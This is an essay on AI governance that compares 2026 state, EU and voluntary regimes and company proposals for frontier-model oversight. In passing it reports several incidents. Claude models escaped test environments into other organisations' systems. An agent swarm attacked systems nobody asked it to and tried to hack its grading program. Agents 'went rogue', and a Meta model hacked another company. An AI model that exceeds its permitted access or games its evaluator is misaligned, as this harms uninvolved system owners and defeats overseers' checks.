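# Whether AI governance regimes align the interests of developers, users and the public

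## The parties, their interests and the rules in force

AI governance consists of the laws, standards and company promises that shape how firms build and release artificial intelligence. Since 2023 much of it has concerned the most capable general models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Lawmakers worry that such a model could help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer systems on its own or escape human control.

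Many AI developers, officials and campaigners say that binding rules for AI models would benefit the companies as well as society. They argue that rules bring predictability, build trust and stop rivals from undercutting each other on safety. Critics answer that rules leave everyone worse off, or that they mainly benefit the leading companies. The two sides disagree partly about facts, such as how developers behave under competition, and partly because they use the word "interests" loosely. A rule can help one AI company and ruin another, or please a company's customers while leaving bystanders unprotected.

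Below, "binding rule" means a legal requirement backed by a penalty, and "voluntary commitment" means a developer's promise that no authority can enforce with a penalty.

### What developers, users and the public want

Developers are companies that train AI models. They want revenue, investment, good staff and the freedom to decide how to run their laboratories. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared nine sets of rules and proposals for advanced AI in *Toward a Federal Framework*. According to that paper, companies favour light frameworks because they want to keep their independence, not necessarily because they want less safety.

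Developers also have their own reasons to avoid accidents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned investors in its 2026 share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The company cited uncertainty about which laws apply when a chatbot causes harm. So even without a new rule, a developer may want both safer models and clearer law. Much of the dispute between the two sides is over how much this motive improves safety.

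A user is a person or business that uses an AI system or builds a product on it. Users want a model that does what they ask correctly and costs little. They also have a stake in safety, because a model that leaks data or deletes files harms its user first.

The public is everyone whom AI affects, including people who never chose to use it. In a nationwide US poll by Reuters and Ipsos in September 2026, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Communities across the country have also opposed new data centres over electricity demand and utility costs. Most users are also members of the public, so the same person can want a compliant assistant at work and strict limits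 on the assistants other people use.

The interests of developers, users and the public conflict most clearly over refusals. A software firm might build a laboratory assistant for biologists on a developer's model, then find that the developer's safeguards block some of their legitimate questions because the same answers could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. The firm asks the developer for fewer refusals. Its complaint is reasonable, and the *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, acknowledges that safeguards can make a model less useful.

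Suppose, for illustration, that the refusals cost the firm $10,000 a year in lost work, and that removing them would add an expected $50,000 a year in harm to strangers, from a tiny chance of an enormous loss. The firm would pay up to $10,000 a year for a model without the refusals, and the developer would happily sell it. Neither would have acted maliciously or made a mistake, and both would gain, but society as a whole would be $40,000 a year worse off.

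Economists call the strangers' loss an externality, which is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and that the parties to it do not take into account. Externalities can be good, as when a programmer uses AI to repair a flaw in free software that millions of other people run. Harmful ones have already occurred on a small scale. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The owners of those systems had no part in the tests. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the broadcaster NPR that developers race and make unsafe decisions, and that the American people bear the consequences.

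Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, takes the opposite view. "There's no conflict between innovation, technology and safety," he said at the White House in September 2026, in remarks that Duball also reported. Huang is partly right. A filter that could tell a biologist from an attacker would serve the firm, the developer and people outside the sale, and developers are working on such tools. Until the filter is that good, someone has to choose how many legitimate questions to block, and the firm and the developer have less reason to want them blocked than people outside the sale do.

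### Leaders, challengers and open-weight publishers

Developers fall into three groups with different interests. Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable models, currently led by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Challengers are smaller companies or later entrants that hope to catch up. Open-weight publishers release a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run or modify it. A company can belong to two groups. DeepSeek, in China, is both a challenger and an open-weight publisher.

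A yearly outside audit is a negligible expense for a company with $20 billion in revenue and a serious one for a start-up. Legislators often respond by exempting small companies, but then the leader pays for an audit that its challenger avoids. The wording that defines which companies and models a law covers therefore matters a lot. An early version of New York's law would have covered cheap models made by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. CSIS attributes that clause to concern about DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025. New York's legislators later removed the clause.

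A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor requests, cut off a customer and quickly repair a faulty safeguard. An open-weight publisher can do none of this for copies on other people's machines. A duty to monitor users would therefore be routine for OpenAI but close to impossible for an open-weight publisher to meet.

Even a voluntary scheme can divide developers. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models with the major companies in August 2026 but did not publish it, and that smaller laboratories were unhappy. Those laboratories can hardly plan around the framework when only their larger rivals have read it.

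### What it means for a rule to align interests

A rule aligns interests when it passes two tests. Under the gain test, each party must be better off with the rule than without it. Under the compliance test, developers bound by the rule must do better by following it than by breaking it, after accounting for fines, lost customers and all other consequences.

A rule can pass the gain test but fail the compliance test. For example, three rival developers might all profit if each tested new models for two extra months, because one public disaster would frighten away everybody's customers. Users and the public would also gain from fewer failures. Suppose a law requires the extra testing and sets a fine of $1 million for skipping it, but a developer that launches two months early earns an extra $100 million. Each developer then has good reason to break the law, even though all three would prefer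 that everyone obey it.

The opposite failure is just as possible. A law might require every developer to be able to shut down all copies of its model, and fine it half its revenue if it cannot. A leading developer that runs every copy on its own servers could comply easily, but an open-weight publisher could comply only by ceasing to publish. It would do so because the fine is worse, and the rule would pass the compliance test. Yet the publisher would lose its business, and users who ran its models on their own computers would lose their supplier. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, contained a shutdown duty that CSIS counts among the bill's most controversial provisions. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan has one.

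The gain test is demanding, and a rule that fails it may still be worth having. A ban on dumping poison into a river, for example, leaves the dumper worse off. The claim about AI rules is that the companies under them gain too, which is more ambitious than claiming that the rules do more good than harm.

### Two races to the bottom

Among companies, a "race to the bottom" is competition in which each developer cuts testing or safeguards because its rivals might. Competition can also produce a "race to the top", in which developers adopt better safety practices to attract staff and customers or improve their reputation.

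In a race to the bottom among governments, states loosen their laws to attract business. New Jersey wrote a permissive company law in 1890, and Delaware tried to copy it. In 1974 the legal scholar William Cary used the phrase when he argued that national standards should replace this competition between states. Scholars disagree about whether such races are common. The political scientist Daniel Drezner calls the idea a myth, arguing that governments answer to voters as well as investors and that a large economy can set its own terms.

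The distinction matters because reducing competition among companies can intensify competition among countries. The usual response to competition among companies is a minimum safety standard that every covered developer must meet. If one country sets such a standard, another can undercut it. A similar concern already influences American policy. According to CSIS, the second Trump administration has treated burdensome regulation as an obstacle to beating China in AI. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

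### The main regimes in December 2026

Congress has passed no general law on frontier models. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light federal law that would override state AI laws (known as preemption), but the states have kept legislating. Three state laws, one European regulation and one voluntary accord now matter most. Most of them sort models by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps).

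| Regime | Status | Whom it covers | Main duties | Enforcer and maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Providers on the EU market; strictest duties from 10^25 operations | All: technical documentation and copyright policy. Top tier: evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | European Commission; 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
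| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; fuller duties from $500 million in yearly revenue | Published safety framework, transparency and incident reports, whistleblower protection | State attorney general; $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports | State attorney general; $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
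| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; takes effect January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Frontier developers; fullest duties for large ones | Much as in California, plus a yearly independent audit | State attorney general; $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed 29 September 2026; first deadlines 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Its six signatories | Internal controls, internal safety team, external auditor, board committee | None |

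The European rules have the broadest scope. They impose basic duties on models trained with at least 10^23 operations, and the European AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, can place a smaller model in the top tier if it judges the model dangerous enough. Publishers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless their model is in that tier. The rules also cover risks that the American laws leave out, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. Because the Act's duties are broadly worded, the Commission issued a Code of Practice in July 2025 with concrete measures. Signing is voluntary, and a developer that follows the code can more easily show that it complies with the Act.

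The choice of threshold changes how many models a law covers. In a May 2026 count cited by CSIS, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. On those figures, Europe's strictest duties would cover about eighteen models, while the main duties in California and New York would cover three, from two companies, OpenAI and xAI. The figures are outside estimates, and a law that depends on them may cover more or fewer developers than its drafters expected.

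Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) records. The law requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It does not set how safe their models must be. Each developer writes its own framework and faces a civil penalty for breaking it, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. SB 53 thus works as a commitment device, which makes a promise credible by making it costly to break. It is a weak safety floor, because a developer can limit its exposure to penalties by promising little. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, defends this design on the grounds that mandatory transparency is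 the right place to start when the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern but sets a shorter deadline for reporting serious incidents. Developers have 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and both states shorten the limit to 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger. Early versions of the act also required outside audits and protected whistleblowers, but the legislature removed both provisions.

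Illinois became the first state to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the whistleblower rules and a disclosure to the state take effect in January 2027, and the safety frameworks and audits a year later. Accounts differ on the deadline for reporting incidents. The bill's sponsor gives it as 72 hours in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, while CSIS gives it as 15 days.

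Lawyers also disagree about whether the three laws form a de facto national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks they do, because frontier developers operate in all three states. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. The duties are similar enough to favour the first view for now, but each new state that legislates could change that and the cost of compliance.

During the passage of SB 53, California's legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company under the law's full duties, with $500 million in revenue, and 0.01% for a developer with $10 billion. The European maximum for the larger company would be $300 million. A developer that considered only fines would compare what it saves by a breach with the fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator finds out. On that basis alone, the state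 laws would fail the compliance test whenever obeying them cost more than a few million dollars. The laws therefore depend on the other consequences of a breach, such as bad publicity, lawsuits or the loss of staff, and on whether developers honour their commitments anyway.

President Trump signed the Accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, to have an internal team and an outside auditor assess those controls, and to have an independent board committee oversee all of this work. The Accord imposes no fines. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law.

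The Accord had no deadlines until December. The six companies have now promised to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027 they are to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "aim" to hold a first compliance review by a board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A signatory could give its promise legal force in California by writing the Accord's audit into the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish. The attorney general could then seek a penalty if the audit did not happen.

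## The case that binding rules serve developers as well as the public

A developer that makes its own promise enforceable gives up some freedom and gets little in return while its rivals stay free. Supporters of binding rules argue that developers gain more when the law binds all serious competitors, because no developer then has to slow down alone and lose ground to the rest. They add that known requirements let companies plan, that outside checks give users grounds for trust, and that an accident at one company damages all the others.

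Evidence can test these claims because they are about how companies, customers and lawmakers behave. But how long people should wait for a new medicine in exchange for a smaller risk of catastrophe is a question of values that evidence cannot settle, and anyone writing a rule that slows AI down has to answer it.

### Why a company might want rules

People who build frontier models say they feel the competitive pressure. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about the prospect that AI will soon automate AI research. The signatories warned that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. They included Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and the chief scientists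 of OpenAI and Meta.

The signatories see launch decisions from the inside, so their statement is some evidence. But signing is easy, and someone who expects a rival to cut corners may be wrong about the rival. Records showing that developers shortened tests because a competitor was about to launch would be stronger evidence. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but they did not ask for a particular law. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that laboratories should start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

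A common rule could help the three developers in the earlier example, which would all profit from two more months of testing, although each could earn an extra $100 million by launching early. Suppose most of that money would come from customers who would otherwise have bought from one of the other two. If all three wait, none loses customers to a rival's early launch, and a law with a large enough fine can keep all three waiting. Amodei (2026) reasons this way in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that coordinated "pacing", or slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, would give frontier developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

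Some revenue depends on when a model launches, though, rather than on who launches first. If each developer would sell $30 million worth of the new model during those two months to people who now buy no AI, the shared delay costs each company $30 million. If a public disaster would cost each of them $1 billion, the extra testing must lower the chance of one by more than three percentage points for the companies to gain. The public could gain from a much smaller reduction, since it bears losses that the companies do not. The rule must also cover every serious competitor, because a foreign or exempt one could still take the customers. Researchers have used formal models to study when a shared minimum standard works under these conditions.

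Companies cannot easily arrange the delay among themselves. Competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back products, and Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. A statute can impose the same delay on everyone without such a deal.

Binding rules also help developers plan. A company that will train a model next year has to book evaluators, set aside computing time for tests and decide which records to keep. It can budget for this work if it knows what the law will require. In a Harvard Kennedy School paper, Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues argue that good AI governance can provide "regulatory clarity and predictability" in which business and innovation thrive. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, promises "regulatory certainty" through a single national framework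 that would override state laws on the same frontier risks.

The same companies also want rules that change as quickly as AI does, which makes the rules harder to predict. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that a government agency review at least once a year which developers the law covers. Under such a law, a company would know how the rules change but not what they will be in two years. Developers might still find it easier to plan for than several state laws, and their compliance costs could help show whether they do.

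One argument for binding rules is that they would help buyers trust products they cannot check themselves. A hospital that buys an AI model cannot check whether the developer guards the model against theft or whether the model deceives its monitors. The hospital can read the developer's safety report, but the developer wants to make the sale. The hospital would learn more from a report by an outsider who has no stake in the company and is free to publish disagreements. Writing for OpenAI as its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026) made the commercial case in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, arguing that technical leadership will matter little if people and institutions "do not trust the technology enough to adopt it". Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, argued that only swift legislation can restore Americans' trust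 in AI. That claim may be too strong, since people also come to trust products that work well for years. Comparing surveys and sales from before and after a law takes effect could show how much the law itself adds to trust.

Amodei's example of a shared accident is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As he describes it, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei thinks it is a mistake to treat this as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He wants every frontier developer to act as if the incident were its own.

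One commercial argument for binding rules is that customers and lawmakers punish the whole industry for one company's accident. Shah (2026) offers some support, reporting in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* that incidents at OpenAI and other developers had prompted calls for tighter regulation, which would apply to careful companies as well as careless ones. If so, each accident also hurts the rivals of the company that caused it, and a careful developer has a selfish reason to want careless ones regulated. But a careful developer could also profit from an accident if its rival's customers switched to it. Rivals' sales and share prices after a serious incident would show which effect is larger.

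### The argument before 2026

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield set out much of this reasoning in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when Askell and Brundage worked at OpenAI. They argued that competition could lead AI companies to invest less in safety than all of them would like, which economists call a collective action problem. Customers, courts and regulators push companies in most industries to make safe products, but the authors doubted that these pressures would be strong enough for AI, partly because outsiders find it hard to judge how safe a system is.

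They also listed five conditions that make cooperation between companies more likely: the companies trust each other, each gains when the others cooperate, a company that cooperates loses little if a rival does not, a company gains little by refusing to cooperate, and all of them suffer if nobody cooperates. A binding rule can change at least two of these conditions. A fine reduces what a company gains by refusing to cooperate, and enforcement against rivals reduces what a cooperating company stands to lose. But in 2019 the authors emphasized joint research, openness to oversight and incentives to follow standards more than a new law.

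By 2023 the emphasis had moved towards law. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, argued that industry self-regulation was a useful start but would not be enough. Its co-authors included Brundage, Hadfield and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper argued that frontier models are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and the abilities spread quickly to other people. It recommended safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what companies are building, and powers to enforce the standards, possibly including licences.

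Microsoft similarly proposed in the same year that a new regulator license powerful models before deployment, along with the data centres used to train them, according to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, a comparison of five companies' positions (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026). Microsoft also proposed "safety brakes" that would let operators of critical infrastructure disconnect a misbehaving system.

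### What the companies now ask for

Anthropic came to support strict rules in stages. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have produced useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore backed laws that made developers disclose their safety practices, including California's SB 53. Amodei now thinks that position is out of date, chiefly because Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models pose serious cybersecurity risks.

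Amodei bases his proposal for the next stage on the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft in the United States. Developers that exceed a threshold of computing power would have to let a qualified outsider test their models in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model failed to meet high safety standards, the government could block or reverse its release. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei also wants protection against political favouritism, so that an official could not delay one company's model to help another.

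Anthropic's framework would apply these rules to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would publish a report on their models' risks at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it. Fines would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue. Anthropic does not specify a percentage, but a fine tied to revenue would avoid the weakness of the small fixed penalties in the state laws.

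The September essay went beyond tests of finished models. Amodei had become convinced that developers must slow the growth of capabilities, partly because of the Hugging Face incident and partly because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors. If AI takes over that work entirely, the result is what researchers call full recursive self-improvement. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training methods as well as its models. Some banking supervisors work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
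- Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that each side complies.

A developer that agrees to slow down needs to know that its rivals are slowing down too, and evaluators inside each company could confirm this. If nobody could verify the agreement, a developer that kept it would risk losing ground to rivals that broke it.

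In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf agrees with Amodei that an unregulated race for customers and investment invites the worst outcomes. But he notes that Anthropic is winning this race, and he objects to letting the industry police itself. A slowdown that preserved every company's current position would benefit the leader most, whatever its motives.

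*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) turns the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. He believes competition for staff and customers can improve safety practices, but does not consider it a substitute for law.

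Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and endorses passages that also reject any weakening of liability, so a developer that complied with the statute could still be sued for failing to take reasonable care. Anthropic would give up some of the predictability that other companies hope to get from regulation. Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, nevertheless considers Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate" and doubts that it justifies the company's part in the race to build more capable AI.

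OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September 2026, a few days before Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Shah reported that the call followed incidents in which some of OpenAI's agents had gone rogue, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Lehane argued that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments". The rules would apply to the few well-funded laboratories with the most capable systems and exempt start-ups and researchers far from the frontier. He also asked governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

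Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes an industry-funded "frontier AI regulatory organization" that a federal agency would supervise. Its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives. One model for the organization is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Google argues that such a body could pay enough to attract AI experts and could change its standards quickly.

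Before releasing a much more capable model, a developer would attest to this body that it had followed its own published safety framework. Auditors would check this claim once a year, and would test the models themselves only once agreed standards existed. Companies could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditors completed their report, which would then go to the regulator in confidence. Confidentiality would protect trade secrets and details that an attacker could use. But the hospital in the earlier example could not read the report, so Google's audits would do less to build users' trust than the public reviews that Anthropic proposes.

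It is unclear how far Google's plan would be binding. The paper describes organisations such as FINRA as enforcing binding rules on their members. But in the company's own announcement, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Walker (2026) calls the audits "voluntary". The difference matters because the design has a real chance of being adopted. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the Trump administration could soon converge on a regulator modelled on FINRA.

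### Whether a government may stop a release

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all accept some form of public oversight for frontier models, but they disagree about what should happen when a test goes badly. Meta, which Pielemeier and colleagues also examined, rejects review before release altogether.

| Company | Proposed check | Could the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Independent evaluators assess models and safeguards in four risk areas | Yes, on specified grounds and with review by a court |
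| Microsoft, 2023 | A new regulator licenses models for deployment | Yes, by refusing a licence |
| OpenAI, 2026 | A federal centre evaluates the most capable models before release | No, it could only recommend changes |
| Google, 2026 | The developer attests that it followed its own framework; auditors check yearly | No discretionary power to block |
| Meta, 2026 | The government receives partly trained models and technical staff during training | No |

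OpenAI's June blueprint would require the most capable models to be evaluated before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. The developer would then publish the findings and its response, and decide whether to launch. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could launch without penalty. Suppose the law allowed 60 days and CAISI could complete two evaluations in that time. If five developers each submitted a model at once, three of the models could be released without a completed evaluation. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the blueprint from the Institute for Security and Technology, likewise argues that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI could keep up with evaluations.

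Such a rule also leaves the original problem partly unsolved. If CAISI finds the same serious danger in two rival models, one developer might hold its model back to fix it while the other publishes the finding, promises improvements and launches. The cautious developer would lose customers, just as it would without the law. Bad publicity and lawsuits may deter the second developer, and OpenAI wants to preserve accountability for severe harm. But if those pressures were reliably strong enough, developers would have less need of a binding rule.

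There are also serious arguments against giving a regulator the power to block a model's release. The regulator can misjudge the model, move too slowly or favour a company with friends in government. Delay also postpones any good the model would do. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued that delaying a release "even by a month" could cause the United States to lose its lead in AI.

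Anthropic has tried to meet such objections by limiting the power. In one version, the agency could not act on its own opinion of a model's risk, but only on one of four specified grounds, such as a missing evaluation or a finding by the developer or the evaluator that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. In another, the agency would have to ask a court to impose the remedy. These limits reduce the danger of abuse, but they also make the system depend heavily on evaluators whom the developers may choose. Anthropic therefore suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random. It presents all of these powers as options and says lawmakers could begin with something lighter.

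### Supporting rules but not their costs

A company can sincerely want regulation and still oppose every version that would burden it. This is a problem for the whole argument, because a rule helps developers only if it stops them from doing something they would otherwise do. A rule that burdens no one does not change behaviour, so it cannot protect a cautious company from a reckless one.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all accept published safety frameworks, regular outside checks and incident reports. They disagree over the more burdensome provisions. OpenAI's blueprint gives the evaluator no veto, and Google wants audit reports kept confidential. If federal legislators removed every provision that any of the three opposed, the result would be close to the law Illinois has already passed, and frontier developers would have to do little that was new. If the federal law also overrode state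 laws on frontier safety, as OpenAI wants, states could no longer add stricter requirements.

Opposition to a provision does not prove bad faith. OpenAI may honestly believe that officials would misuse a veto, and Anthropic had defensible reasons at the time for holding back from stricter rules for years. A company's conduct is more informative than its general statements. Anthropic's decision to admit embedded evaluators before any law required it counts in its favour, because outsiders with that much access can find and report things that embarrass the company.

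OpenAI's record this autumn is mixed. In September, Lehane announced its support for four California bills, on independent safety assessments, AI auditors, children's chatbots and the screening of synthetic DNA. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of them, and said that the recent jump in capabilities had changed its mind. But the legislature had already passed all four, so the endorsement could influence Governor Newsom's decision but not the text. OpenAI also supports independent audits in a Massachusetts bill, and it announced this while legislators were still considering the bill and the support could affect the outcome. The additional cost to OpenAI may be small, though, since Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028 anyway.

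## The case that markets and existing law align interests better than new rules

Opponents of new AI rules argue that developers already have good reasons to build safe models. Customers pay more for systems that work reliably, and courts make companies pay when their products cause harm. Regulators know less about AI than the people who build it, and the technology changes every few months, so a mandate is likely to require the wrong precautions. It would then delay useful products without removing the risks that prompted it.

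This argument is much stronger for harms to customers than for harms to strangers. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the customer can complain, demand a refund and switch to a rival. If the agent helps a criminal shut down a hospital that never dealt with the developer, the hospital can only sue.

### Meta and the White House

Among developers, Meta makes the fullest case against new rules. In *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), its chief executive, Zuckerberg, treats "balance of power as the foundation of safety". He argues that everyone should be able to direct powerful AI because people disagree about what makes a good life, and that history gives little reason to trust a small group to direct it for them. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he worries more about centralization than about any specific risk that others discuss. To someone with that worry, a regulator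 that can block a model is itself a danger, which helps explain why Meta rejects review before release.

Zuckerberg does want officials to be prepared. Social Media Today quotes him as saying the government should have advance knowledge of new capabilities, resources to "harden critical systems" and perhaps a head start in using the most advanced ones. Meta's offer of partly trained models and staff, which Pielemeier and colleagues describe, would serve that purpose. The proposal is a concession that a new model can endanger people who never bought it. But it may protect them too little, because a model can gain abilities late in training, after officials have examined it.

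In September, three days after the heads of several rival companies backed a coordinated slowdown, Zuckerberg (2026) argued on X that one was unnecessary. He wrote that people will not want agents that fail to do what they ask, so "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind." He also argued that labs face significant liability if their models cause harm. According to CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026), his view is that competition and liability give each company enough reason to act individually.

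He offered Meta's own conduct as evidence, saying the company had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security without first asking its rivals to do the same. If that account is right, it counts against the claim that competition prevents any developer from slowing down alone. But Meta was not among the leading frontier developers, so it may have had less to lose from a delay than OpenAI or Anthropic would. Sam Altman, by contrast, acknowledged that people had reason to fear that competitive pressure would prevent AI companies from putting safety first, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *扎克伯格加入AI安全论战* (2026).

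Zuckerberg's point about customers also covers only some of the danger. An agent that does what its user asks is aligned with that user, even if the user wants help with a burglary. Customers have little influence over accidents inside a laboratory, either. The Claude models that entered other organisations' systems did so from test environments, before any customer could have noticed a fault. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Zuckerberg's August essay appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company.

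Some critics focus on Zuckerberg's motives. Platformer, a technology newsletter, points to Meta's aggressive lobbying against state AI rules, and *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) contrasts Altman's and Amodei's long record of concern about runaway AI with Zuckerberg's record in social media. These are reasons to check his factual claims carefully, but they do not show that customers and courts are too weak to keep AI safe.

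Nvidia's Jensen Huang goes further than Zuckerberg. He says AI needs no new laws or regulation because safety is an engineering problem, as 凤凰网 also reports, and he has urged AI companies to "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Engineers do have to invent the safeguards, but Huang's argument leaves open who pays them to work on safeguards that protect third parties and that no customer has asked for.

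The Trump administration opposes strict rules partly because it fears losing ground to China and partly because it doubts the danger. In September, Trump said that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*). CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* quotes him saying that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT". Two weeks later he signed the voluntary White House Accord.

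News reports differ on what kind of AI regulation Trump opposed in November. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that he opposed "robust" regulation in a speech to Asian and Pacific leaders, while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "globalist regulation" in the same speech. The second wording is aimed at international control, so it would leave room for a strict American law, which the first would rule out. Trump also said in the speech that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management, which is hard to reconcile with his remark in September.

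### What customers will pay for

Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, argues that American AI companies could compete on safety, as Volvo did. Carmakers once believed that safety did not sell, and Ford gained no competitive advantage when it offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956. Three years later Volvo made the three-point belt standard and let its competitors use the design, nine years before American law required seat belts in new cars. Volvo became one of the best-known car brands in the world. Drivers had a selfish reason to value its invention, though, because a seat belt protects the person inside the car and does nothing for pedestrians.

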